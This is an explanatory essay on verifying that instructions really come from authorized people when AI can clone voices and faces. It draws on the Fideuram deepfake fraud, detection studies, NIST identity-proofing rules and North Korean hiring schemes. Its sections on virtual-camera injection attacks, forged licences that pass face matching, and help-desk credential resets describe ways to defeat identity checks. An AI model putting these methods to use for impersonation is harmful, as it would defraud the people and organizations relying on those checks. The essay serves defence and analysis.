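# Authenticating human instructions when AI can forge identity

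## What has to be shown before an instruction counts

Some decisions count only when particular people make them. A bank pays on the order of an officer with the power to give it, a will needs its maker's signature, and a board resolution needs the votes of enough directors. Whoever then acts on the decision, often someone who was not in the room, must judge whether it came from the people entitled to make it. For a long time, people did this largely by recognizing a voice on the telephone, a face on a screen, or a colleague's way of writing. AI can now imitate all of these, so an instruction that sounds right may be forged. An instruction may also be valid even if it looks artificial, because people have begun to let AI systems speak and act for them.

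A sanctioned human is a person entitled under a rule to give a certain instruction, alone or with others. Authentication means checking that a message or act comes from the person whose name it bears. Authorization is a permission or instruction from someone entitled to give it. Attribution means treating an act as a particular person's, in fact or in law. A deepfake is AI-made sound, image or video that imitates a real person, and a voice clone is AI-made speech in a particular person's voice.

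### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026 Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, sent €95 million to fraudsters. The account in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) comes from two people familiar with the matter. Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. He then received a phone call in which the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm confirmed the request. Molesini believed it and told his finance department to make the transfers, most of them to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The bank soon noticed irregularities and raised the alarm, and authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped it recover roughly €53 million. About €36 million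 is still missing. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

Those figures leave about €6 million unexplained. Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, gives a fuller breakdown and attributes it to a seizure decree of the Court of Milan: eleven transfers totaling €95.18 million, of which €42.565 million came back from Hong Kong, €13.1 million is blocked in a Portuguese bank and about €39.5 million is gone. The site is minor, but its sums add up and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the loss at €39.5 million, so the higher figure is probably the better one.

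The fraudulent request was plausible. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere della Sera's reconstruction, the false Messina said that technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly, and the sum was normal for that kind of deal. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details. Williams adds that Molesini noticed that the WhatsApp number was not the one he had for Messina, but the familiar tone convinced him. He also received a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed. Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of finance got a fake message telling him to expect a call from Molesini about urgent and confidential transfers, and the real Molesini then called him. The first payment went out on the day of the first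 message.

Molesini, the chairman, needed to check the phone number, and calling Messina back on the number he already had would probably have stopped the fraud. Even if the message had come from Messina, Molesini would still have needed to know that Messina had approved the account numbers in the emails, that nobody had tricked Messina, and that the chief executive of a parent company may use a chat message to order a subsidiary's treasury to pay for an acquisition. The forged power of attorney suggests that the fraudsters had thought about this last requirement. The message, call, emails and legal document seemed to confirm one another, but they all came from the same people.

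### Five questions

These checks are easier to examine one at a time in a hypothetical case. An AI system follows a set of written rules. A change to the rules is valid if five of seven named trustees approve it, and an administrator then installs it. A new text arrives with five approvals attached.

For each approval, the administrator has to establish who acted, whether that person approved this content, whether they meant it, whether they were free and informed, and whether they had the authority to decide it. Confirming the person's identity settles only the first of these questions, and an approval can pass any four of them and fail the fifth.

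Suppose a trustee reads the change, likes it, and tells her assistant that she will approve it that night. The assistant, trying to be useful, logs in under her name and approves it at noon. She holds the office, she wants this text to pass, and nobody has pressed or misled her, but she has not acted. That matters in practice if she changes her mind at three o'clock, as she has every right to do, because the change has already been approved in her name.

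A second trustee personally approves a change that lets the AI system spend up to $10,000 without asking anyone. Before his approval reaches the administrator, somebody changes the limit in the text to $100,000. The trustee acted deliberately, understood what he was approving, and had the authority to approve it, but the administrator receives his genuine approval with a different text from the one he approved.

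An instruction can also meet every other condition without the person having meant it. Suppose the trustees rehearse a new voting system and use the pending proposal as their sample text. One of them presses "approve" to see if the button works, and the system files a vote. She pressed the button herself, the text is exactly the one she saw, no one deceived her, and she is allowed to vote on such changes, but she only meant to test the software.

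Molesini's order to his finance department is a real example of the fourth failure. He gave the order, meant its content, and intended it to take effect. Reuters does not report what a Fideuram chairman may order alone, but if these transfers were within his powers, the failure was that he decided on false information. Coercion causes the same kind of failure, since a trustee who approves a change because someone is threatening her family may have every fact right and still not be deciding freely. Whether such an order should bind anyone is a hard question because the people who carry it out usually cannot see the lie or the threat, so a sensible set of rules settles it in advance.

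An approval can be sincere and informed but still void. Suppose five trustees meet, read the text of a change, debate it and approve it, but one trustee's term ended last week. The change fails because it has only four of the five valid approvals it needs. Authority here is also joint, so a sitting trustee can approve a change but can't make one alone. An authentic message from her saying "change the rules today" counts as at most one of the five approvals.

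These questions overlap somewhat. A trustee who misreads a clause could count as not having meant it or as not having been informed, and it matters little which. In practice, people tend to treat good evidence on one question as if it also settled the others. Molesini felt sure about who was calling and seems to have trusted the account numbers and the power of attorney as a result.

### Synthetic or not, authorized or not

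Public discussion of deepfakes is mostly about whether audio or video is synthetic. That is a separate question from whether an instruction is authorized, because authorized and unauthorized instructions both occur in real and in synthetic media.

| | Authorized act | Unauthorized act |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic media** | A leader's AI avatar delivers a statement that the leader has approved | A clone of a lawyer's voice confirms a payment the lawyer has never heard of |
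| **Unaltered media** | A trustee approves the change on an ordinary video call | Someone replays a real recording of a trustee saying "I approve," made at an earlier vote on another matter |

Synthetic and authorized speech was once a curiosity, and 2026 has supplied a good deal of it. The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026) describes an avatar that mimics Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's voice and appearance and answers the public in English and Malay. In business, Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal communications and then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Russia itself shared an AI-generated selfie of Vladimir Putin, the subject of Euronews' *Politicians' AI-use on the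 rise as Russia shares fake Putin selfie* (2026). A detector that flagged any of these as synthetic would be right, and its finding would have no bearing on whether the person or office behind them stood by them. (An avatar that composes its own answers raises a further difficulty, since its owner has approved the avatar and not each sentence; that belongs with AI agents in general.)

Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, is in detention awaiting trial. In IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026), he addresses the public through an AI-generated likeness, which pledges free school lunches. The video is synthetic, but Veliaj is behind it. Examining the video can't establish whether a mayor in pre-trial detention is still entitled to commit the city to providing those lunches.

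The replayed recording is the opposite case. The audio is real and the trustee meant what she said, but she was talking about something else. Even a flawless detector will pass the recording as unaltered, and an administrator who treats that result as approval will install a change the trustee never saw.

Detecting fakes and authenticating instructions are therefore different tasks, and progress on the first does not automatically help with the second. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector identifies synthetic media perfectly, and that 80 in every 100 unauthorized instructions use synthetic media while only 1 in 100 authorized ones do. An alarm is then strong evidence that an instruction is unauthorized, because synthetic media is 80 times as common among unauthorized instructions. If executives and politicians start using avatars, so that 40 in 100 authorized instructions are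 synthetic too, that ratio drops to 2. If one instruction in a thousand is unauthorized, the chance that an alarm points to an unauthorized instruction falls from about 7 percent to about 0.2 percent, even though the detector works as well as before.

Detection is still useful in some cases. If a caller claims to be speaking live and in person, proof that the voice is synthetic refutes the claim, and a good detector on Molesini's telephone might have saved Fideuram a great deal of money. It would have helped less with other parts of the fraud, because anybody could have typed the first WhatsApp message without AI, and the real chairman gave his head of finance the order that started the transfers.

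### Three families of tests

People use three kinds of tests to authenticate instructions. A cryptographic test checks that the sender holds a secret key, a number that only the sender should have. A procedural test checks that people followed the agreed steps, such as a callback, a second approver or a waiting period. A presence-based test checks that a living person is physically at a certain place or device at a certain time.

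The administrator could confirm that the trustees approve the new text in several ways. Each trustee might sign the change with their own key. The administrator might call all five on numbers collected in advance and then wait a week before installing anything, or might require them to meet in one room and vote by raising their hands. A valid signature ties an approval tightly to one exact text, which a show of hands does not. Meeting in one room makes it much harder for an outsider with a stolen key to vote. None of these methods does much on its own to protect a trustee who has been lied to.

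The administrator can also err by accepting a false approval or rejecting a real one, and the five-of-seven rule determines the consequences of each error. If four trustees sincerely favor a change, a forger needs only one false approval to pass it, so the rule protects least when real support is just short of five. If the tests are so strict that three trustees cannot pass them, because they have lost a key or cannot travel, only four can vote, and no change is possible even if all seven want it.

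## How much a voice, a face or a live video still proves

An administrator who has valid approvals from four trustees and a voice message from a fifth must decide how much the message proves. That depends on how easily someone could have faked it and how often people and software detect such fakes.

### How the fakes work

A voice-cloning program is trained on a very large number of recordings to learn how human voices differ. It converts a sample of a new voice into a list of numbers that describe the speaker's distinctive characteristics, then turns typed text into speech with those characteristics. Voice conversion, a related method, starts from speech instead of text, so the forger talks and the listener hears another person's voice. Ten seconds of speech can be enough for a clone, according to AIP Publishing, which publishes an acoustics journal, and a recorded conference talk contains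 far more than that.

Live face-replacement software tracks the position and expression of the forger's face in each frame, draws the target's face over it with the same expression, and sends the altered video to the call program as if it came from an ordinary webcam. Some programs need only one photograph of the target. Romero-Moreno writes in *The enforced technical mandate* (2026) that live swaps still tend to rely on generative adversarial networks. These are pairs of AI models that train against each other, one making images and the other trying to pick out the fakes. Newer diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise, produce more realistic video. Romero-Moreno cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25 million in 2024 because of a video conference with deepfaked participants.

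### What listeners can tell

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips of one person, and for 83 percent of pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same voice. To check that listeners weren't answering "same" to everything, the researchers also paired each speaker with the most similar real voice they could find. The median listener answered "same" for 11 percent of those pairs.

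The administrator can turn such figures into a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the caller is genuine divided by its probability if the caller is a forger. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. On Barrington and colleagues' medians, the judgment "that's her" has a ratio of about 9 when the alternative is a human soundalike, but only 1.2 when it is a voice clone.

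Tang and Groh (November 2026) found almost the same figure for clones in *VIPBench*, a much larger study. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. They made each clone from a single recording, typically about 12 seconds long.

| Share of "same person" answers | Two real recordings of one person | A real recording and a clone | Two different people | Ratio against a clone |
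|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues (medians) | 100% | 83% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Tang and Groh (means) | 69% | 59% | 26% | 1.2 |

The figures in the first column differ so much mainly because the studies used different kinds of recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers all recorded themselves through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different. When Tang and Groh used two stretches of one recording, "same" answers rose to 91 percent. A phone call from a trustee who has a cold and is in a car is closer to the harder condition, in which listeners compare clips from different recordings.

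Those numbers would make voice recognition a poor way to run the trustees' vote. Suppose the administrator knows the trustees' voices about as well as Tang and Groh's listeners knew theirs, which was not very well: in 78 percent of trials they failed to name the speaker. If the administrator recognizes each genuine trustee 69 percent of the time, all five genuine approvals get through only about 16 percent of the time. A forger who already has four real approvals, meanwhile, can clone each of the three remaining trustees in turn, and at 59 percent a try will get at least one of them accepted about 93 percent of the time. (Both sums treat the calls as independent, which is generous to neither side in particular.)

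Researchers have more often asked whether people can tell a real voice from a synthetic one. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the older work, pooling 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5 percent of the time overall, 62 percent for audio and 57 percent for video, and the margin of error on the overall figure includes 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Barrington and colleagues tested another 300 listeners, who correctly labeled 67 percent of the real clips and 61 percent of the clones. They did better with longer clips, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. The researchers also note that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, which people on an ordinary call may not do.

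With more source material, the gap nearly closes. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made clones of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*). Fifty listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment, which also had 50 listeners but included some generic AI voices, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Real voices were therefore 1.03 to 1.07 times as likely as clones to be judged human. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which took away some clues, but a bad phone line can also do this.

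### What changed in 2026

Müller and Choong (2026) conclude in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. They reran an online listening game from 2021 with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems, up from 472 players and 13 systems. Players correctly accepted only 64.1 percent of real recordings, down from 72.7 percent. They spotted fakes about as often as before, 71.2 percent of the time compared with 72.9 percent.

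That may be so, but Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest a less sweeping explanation. Their listeners judged a set of real voices to be human 81 percent of the time when the fakes in the test were generic AI voices. Another group judged the same recordings human only 62 percent of the time when the fakes were clones. Good fakes make listeners more suspicious of the real voices in the same test, so Müller and Choong's players, who faced much better fakes than players did in 2021, might have become warier only while playing.

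Although the overall detection rate for fakes was steady, the rate differed between types of system. Players caught 75 to 77 percent of fakes from some older and some open systems, but only 61.3 percent from commercial services, which fraudsters are most likely to use. Barrington and colleagues found almost exactly the same rate for ElevenLabs clones two years earlier.

Other 2026 results point the same way but are weaker evidence. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played each of Lavan and colleagues' voices once to 172 people, who got 54 percent right. How sure they felt did not predict whether they were right. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote scam-call scripts and had both people and generic AI voices read them. Listeners scored 37.5 percent, which is worse than chance,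 but with only 22 listeners and 16 clips, a repeat of the study could easily give a different number.

Present evidence suggests that knowing a speaker helps people detect a cloned voice less than one would hope. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 Spanish listeners told real from cloned celebrities 76.7 percent of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9 percent when they did not, a difference that could be chance. Language mattered more, and the same listeners fell to 55 percent on Japanese. These results may not apply to colleagues, whom people know better than celebrities. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of a friend's voice. They tended to find the clone less trustworthy than the real recording, or no more trustworthy, while strangers tended to prefer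 the clone. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people who recognized a cloned voice often remarked on how it differed from the original. Close acquaintances may well notice something, but nobody in these last two studies had to decide whether to obey a caller. Molesini, the Fideuram chairman, knew the lawyer personally and still thought he recognized the voice.

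Training does little to help listeners detect AI voices. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after each clip, and their accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen, then stopped rising. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a short course changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers.

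### Faces and video

People do somewhat better when they can see as well as hear. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers made 780 judgments and correctly identified 79 percent of the real videos and 72 percent of the deepfakes, with the same confidence in both. They were therefore about 2.8 times as likely to call a real video real as to call a deepfake real (0.79/0.28). That is stronger evidence than a voice provides, but still weak grounds for approving a large payment. The 24 viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) scored 81 percent overall and 54 percent on the harder fakes. The researchers had sorted fakes into easy and hard by how often viewers caught them, so part of that gap comes from the sorting itself.

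Ivory and colleagues' participants correctly told real from fake still faces 65 percent of the time. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier experiments on faces and found 62.2 percent accuracy even in those that tried to improve people's performance.

All these results are for prepared material. On a live call, the viewer can ask the other person to do something unexpected, which should make a fake easier to spot. But the viewer also has to pay attention to what the call is about.

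### Machines that recognize voices and detect fakes

Some banks let customers access their accounts by voice. Software measures how similar the caller's speech is to a stored sample, and the bank sets the threshold above which it accepts the caller. Developers usually report the software's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly rejects genuine speakers as often as it wrongly accepts other people.

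Tang and Groh measured this for eleven publicly available models. On real recordings, the best four had equal error rates of 1.5 to 1.9 percent. A match by one of them is therefore more than 50 times as likely from the right person as from another human speaker, a ratio no listener comes close to. The researchers then repeated the test with clones, counting a clone as a correct match for the person it imitates, and the error rates rose only to between 3.0 and 4.6 percent. At that threshold, the models matched more than 95 percent of clones to the people they imitated. The ratio for a match is therefore close to 1 against a clone, slightly worse than for a human listener.

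This is to be expected from software trained only to tell speakers apart, because cloning programs are built to reproduce the same features that the software compares. Tang and Groh conclude that a bank relying on such a model alone would probably accept clones. They did not test any bank's own system, and a bank can add a separate detector for synthetic speech, though its security against clones then depends on that detector.

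Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the listening game. It was right 94.5 percent of the time overall, and more than 99 percent of the time on four of the ten families of speech systems. Its accuracy fell to 83.7 percent on speech from autoregressive language models, which generate sound piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. If the detector also passes 94.5 percent of genuine speech, it is about 6 times as likely to give a "real" verdict to genuine speech as to a fake from that family (0.945/0.163). That is much better evidence than a human listener's judgment, but still far too weak to authenticate a speaker on its own.

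Detectors in use may do worse than even this result suggests. The test was done in-house, and one of the researchers works partly for a company that sells synthetic speech. Müller and Choong themselves note that detectors do poorly on unfamiliar systems, and a forger can choose a new one. Results for images and video are even less consistent. In *Is this real?*, the detection algorithm did better on deepfake images than on deepfake videos, and ordinary people beat it on the videos.

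### Liveness tests

A liveness test is meant to show that a live person is in front of the camera. On a phone, the app usually starts by finding a face in the picture. It may then ask the user to turn their head or read out freshly chosen digits, so that an old recording will not match, or it may flash colors on the screen and check how they reflect off the skin. Some apps only analyze texture, depth and small movements. The software scores how likely the face is to be live, but this score shows only that somebody is there. A separate step ties the face to a name by comparing it with a stored photograph, and that link is no more reliable than the identity check someone made at enrolment, when the photograph went on file.

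The older way to cheat is to show the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on another screen or a mask. The industry term for the defense, which Romero-Moreno also uses, is presentation attack detection. It looks for physical traces of the fake, like a flat surface where a nose should stand out, glare from a screen or the edge of a mask.

The other attack bypasses the camera. The forger installs software that poses as a camera and feeds the app whatever video the forger chooses, so there is no paper, screen or mask for the first kind of defense to find. If the video is a live face swap, instructions to turn the head don't help much either, because a real person is following them behind the false face. Injection attack detection therefore has to examine where the video came from, and much of its evidence is about the device rather than the face. It may check for virtual camera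 software or a tampered app, or require proof from the phone's hardware that its own camera took the pictures.

Such defenses sometimes work. Romero-Moreno describes a 2024 case in which someone impersonating a US resident tried to get into a federal agency, and the liveness test disrupted the virtual camera feed so that the false face visibly glitched. But a buyer needs to know what share of attacks pass and what share of live people fail, as measured by someone other than the seller, with separate figures for injection attacks. Most of the numbers in circulation are not of this kind. Romero-Moreno cites a 2,665 percent surge in injection attacks reported by iProov, which sells protection against them, but a count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded.

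Without those error rates, it is hard to say how much a passed test proves. If the test admits 95 percent of live users and 5 percent of attackers, a live user is 19 times as likely to pass as an attacker. If a particular injection tool gets through half the time, a live user is only 1.9 times as likely to pass as a forger who has that tool, and the forger will probably have tried it beforehand.

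### Adding up the evidence

Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to ‘break human judgment’* quotes James E. Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, as saying that deepfakes expose "how many organizations still rely on recognition instead of verification." A worked example with assumed numbers shows roughly how large the difference between recognition and verification can be. The number assumed for clones is in line with the measurements above.

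A finance officer gets a phone call from a familiar voice ordering an urgent transfer. The request is odd enough that the officer considers it as likely to be forged as genuine. The officer would recognize the real person's voice 90 percent of the time and be fooled by a clone 80 percent of the time, so recognizing the voice is about 1.1 times as likely if the call is genuine as if it is forged (0.9/0.8). The officer then calls the person back on a number already on file, and the person confirms the order. A genuine order would be confirmed this way 95 percent of the time, because people are sometimes out, and a forged one 0.5 percent of the time, so confirmation is 190 times as likely if the order is genuine.

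| | If genuine | If forged | Ratio | Chance of forgery afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | | | 50% |
| Familiar voice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Confirmed call back | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 0.5% |

The last column is the starting odds multiplied by each ratio in turn. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, multiplying by 1.125 for the voice and 190 for the callback gives odds of about 214 to 1 that the order is genuine. The voice adds almost nothing, because the chance of forgery would be 0.52 percent with the callback alone and is 0.47 percent with both.

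If the only possible impostor were a human mimic, recognizing the voice would be strong evidence. If one mimic in a hundred could pass, the ratio would be 0.9/0.01, or 90, and recognition alone would cut the chance of forgery from 50 percent to 1.1 percent. One in a hundred may be too low, at least for voices the listener does not know well. The median listener in Barrington and colleagues' study accepted 11 percent of similar strangers as the same person, and Tang and Groh's listeners accepted 26 percent of different speakers. People probably trusted telephone voices partly because good mimics were scarce.

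The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If only one instruction in a thousand is forged, the chance of forgery is about 0.1 percent before anyone checks, which is why offices could rely on a familiar voice for so long. The chance is higher for an urgent, secret transfer to a new account abroad. Details can also count against an instruction. Molesini noticed that the message came from a number he did not have for Messina. If one genuine message in twenty comes from an unknown number, and nineteen forged ones in twenty do, that detail has a ratio of 1/19 and raises the chance of forgery from 50 to 95 percent.

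Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a convincing voice does not make a confirmed call back more likely, either among forged orders or among genuine ones. A capable forger breaks this assumption, because someone who has cloned the voice may also have taken over the phone line and can use the clone to answer the call back. If half of the forgers with a good clone could do that, the second ratio would be 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the chance of forgery would be 32 percent after two apparently successful checks. The message, call, emails and power of attorney at Fideuram were likewise closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

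### How low the chance has to be

Whether 0.5 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. Call the chance of forgery p, the gain from acting now B, and the loss if the order is forged L. Acting brings in B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it pays only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. Rearranged, the rule is to act only if

p < B / (B + L).

Suppose a prompt transfer is worth €1 million to the bank and a forged one would cost it €95 million, roughly the amount that left Fideuram. The officer should then pay only if the chance of forgery is below 1/96, or about 1 percent. The familiar voice alone leaves that chance at 47 percent, far above the limit, and even the mimic-era voice leaves it slightly above, at 1.1 percent. The call back brings it under the limit, but with less room than a ratio of 190 suggests. If a little over 1 percent of forgers could get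 a false confirmation, instead of the assumed 0.5 percent, the officer should not pay.

L is the loss left after any recovery, so a bank that could count on getting half its money back might accept a higher limit. Fideuram did recover more than half, but nobody could have guaranteed that in advance. B is easier to get wrong. It is the benefit of acting now instead of after another check, and it is usually much smaller than the value of the deal. Fraudsters insist on urgency partly because it makes B look large. If waiting until tomorrow would cost €10,000, the limit drops to about 0.01 percent, and a single call back no longer meets it.

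The trustees' administrator will seldom gain much by installing a rule change today instead of next week. If the gain from acting sooner is a thousandth of the harm a forged rule could do, the administrator should wait unless the chance of forgery is below 0.1 percent. An approval that still has a 0.5 percent chance of being forged therefore needs at least one more check that the same forger could not also pass.

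## Enrolling the right people and replacing lost credentials

Calling back a number on file helps only if the number belongs to the right person. The same is true of checking a stored photograph or a cryptographic key. Enrolment ties each of these to a name, and if an impostor enrolled under that name, every later check will work as designed and accept the impostor.

A trustee who signs electronically has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. She signs with the private key and keeps it secret, and anyone can use the public key to check her signatures. The administrator keeps a list of each trustee's public key. If an impostor's key is listed under her name, the impostor's signatures will pass the check and her own will fail it.

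A valid signature is strong evidence that the holder of the enrolled key signed, but it is equally likely whether that holder is the real trustee or an impostor. Its likelihood ratio on that question is 1, so more signatures don't change the odds that the holder is an impostor. If one enrolment in 200 went to an impostor, then even with perfect signatures there would be a 0.5 percent chance that any given approval came from an impostor, and a 3.4 percent chance that an impostor held at least one of the seven seats.

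### Identity proofing, step by step

Identity proofing means establishing which real person an applicant is, to a stated level of confidence. In the United States the main rules come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current guideline, SP 800-63-4, dates from July 2025. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but others may adopt it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part on enrolment.

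The organization that enrolls people, called the provider here, first collects evidence of identity and basic details such as name, date of birth, address and a government-issued number.

The aim here is to single out one person, since many people may share a name. Temoshok and colleagues grade the evidence by how carefully its issuer checked the holder's identity and how hard it is to fake. A phone account can be fair evidence, a driver's license is usually strong, and a passport with a digitally signed chip is superior.

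The provider then checks that the evidence is genuine. Staff or software examine the document's security features, and the provider compares its details with the issuer's records or another reliable source. Scanning software may accept up to 10 percent of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10 percent of genuine ones. A chip is much harder to fake because the issuer signed its contents with a private key that the forger does not have.

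Next, the provider matches the evidence to the applicant, usually by comparing the applicant's face with the portrait on the document. Software that does this must wrongly match no more than one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject no more than one genuine applicant in 100. Applicants can instead return a code mailed to their address on record, or log in to an account tied to the evidence. Correctly answering questions about one's personal history does not count.

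Finally, the provider issues the credential and sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that a victim of impersonation has a chance to object.

A forger can pass the face match by printing a driver's license with a trustee's name, birth date and license number but his own photograph. The details match the issuer's records, and his face matches the portrait on the license. He also passes the liveness test because he is physically in front of the camera. Only the document inspection can then catch him, and it may miss one fake in ten. The provider can close this gap by comparing the applicant's face with the portrait in the issuer's records or by requiring a document with a signed chip.

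The guideline has three identity assurance levels, or IALs:

| Level | Evidence | Setting | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Remote or on site, with or without staff | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL1 | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
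| IAL3 | Same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | On site, with a trained agent | Advanced forgery and deception, later denial by the applicant |

IAL2 and IAL3 require the same documents and differ mainly in where the applicant is. At IAL3, the agent may watch the applicant by video from another building, but only through a kiosk the provider controls, so the applicant cannot choose the camera.

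Temoshok and colleagues regard every kind of remote proofing as vulnerable in some way to injected video. Providers must now look for virtual cameras and tampered devices, and analyze all submitted media for signs of forgery. On live video calls, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. Providers must test their forgery detectors and disclose the miss rates to client organizations on request, but the rules set no maximum miss rate.

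### Four ways to enrol someone

Remote enrolment without staff takes the applicant a few minutes and requires little more than a phone. It stops people who have only a stolen name and number, and it makes bulk fraud harder. But it assumes that the camera feed is genuine and that the document belongs to the person holding it, and nobody is there to notice anything odd. Attackers can also retry with little effort. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

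The state authorizes notaries to witness signatures. In a video notarization, the notary checks the signer's identity over a live link, watches them sign and usually keeps a recording. A trustee could use such a session to sign a statement that a certain public key is hers. She would have to pay a fee and make an appointment, but her witness would be someone who could lose their license for misconduct. The recording makes it harder for her to deny the signature later, and the notary may notice if she seems confused or frightened. But the notary still relies on video from a camera that the signer controls. Many American states have also relied on personal-history questions to identify signers in video notarizations, and NIST does not accept such questions as proof of identity.

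Enrolling people in person requires travel and staff time, which adds up when seven trustees live in different countries. It avoids relying on the applicant's camera, and an impostor has to show up and risk arrest. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, considers physical attacks much less scalable than online ones. A lookalike with a stolen passport may still get through, as may anyone who bribes the enrolment agent. NIST therefore requires controls against staff collusion and yearly tests of how well staff compare faces. An ordinary notary's office may do much less, since a notary who inspects a license by eye often can't check it with the issuer.

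People who already know the applicant can vouch for them. This takes up the witnesses' time and exposes them to blame, but it can stop a forger with flawless papers, because a colleague of ten years will see that the applicant is the wrong person. It also helps applicants who have lost their papers or never had any. Vouching depends on witnesses who are honest, know the applicant well, and are who they claim to be. Temoshok and colleagues accept such witnesses at IAL1 and IAL2, and require the provider to check each witness's identity to at least the level the applicant is seeking, which makes it harder for two impostors to vouch for each other.

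### Impostors who got the job

Employers enrol people too, when they give a new hire an account and a laptop. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced five guilty pleas over schemes that placed overseas IT workers, including North Koreans, at more than 136 American companies. Three of the defendants, in Georgia, lent their identities to workers abroad between about 2019 and 2022. The three kept the company laptops at home and installed remote access software so the workers seemed to be in the United States. Two of them also took drug tests in the workers' place.

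Careful identity proofing would not have stopped this, because the lenders' documents were real and the people who came to the drug tests matched them. The employers needed to know whether the person they had checked was the one doing the work. They might have found out by occasionally meeting the employee in person to discuss the job.

In other schemes, identity checks failed at different points. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, stole Americans' identities and sold them to overseas workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies. Those employers failed to match the identities to the applicants. Erick Prince's company supplied "certified" IT workers whom he knew to be abroad and using false or stolen identities. His clients in effect relied on Prince to vouch for the workers, while he earned more than $89,000 from the scheme.

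Prosecutions have not ended the practice. The Washington Times (2026) reported prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two men who helped place North Korean workers at more than 100 companies. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that six months later the authorities announced the seizure of 187 computers and an indictment covering more than 70 companies. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes how the practice has spread to other occupations.

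AI has made such fraud easier but isn't essential to it. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, describes a cell that used AI in job interviews, but the Justice Department's account of the Georgia scheme doesn't mention AI. These cases can't show how often good identity proofing fails, because they include only impostors who were caught, and many of the employers probably checked less than IAL2 requires.

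### Recovery as a second enrolment

People lose keys and forget passwords, so most systems have a way to give them new ones. Whoever gets the new credential gets the account, which makes recovery a second enrolment. It is often less secure than the first, because the applicant is in a hurry and the staff want to help.

Clorox, the maker of cleaning products, blames an August 2023 cyberattack on the help desk it had hired the IT company Cognizant to run. Its lawsuit alleges that an intruder phoned and asked for access. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes from a transcript in the suit. When the caller complained of having no password, the agent answered, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" According to TechInformed, Clorox alleges that the staff also reset the employee's multi-factor credentials, the extra proof of identity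 meant to protect the account if a password leaks, so both protections depended on the same phone conversation.

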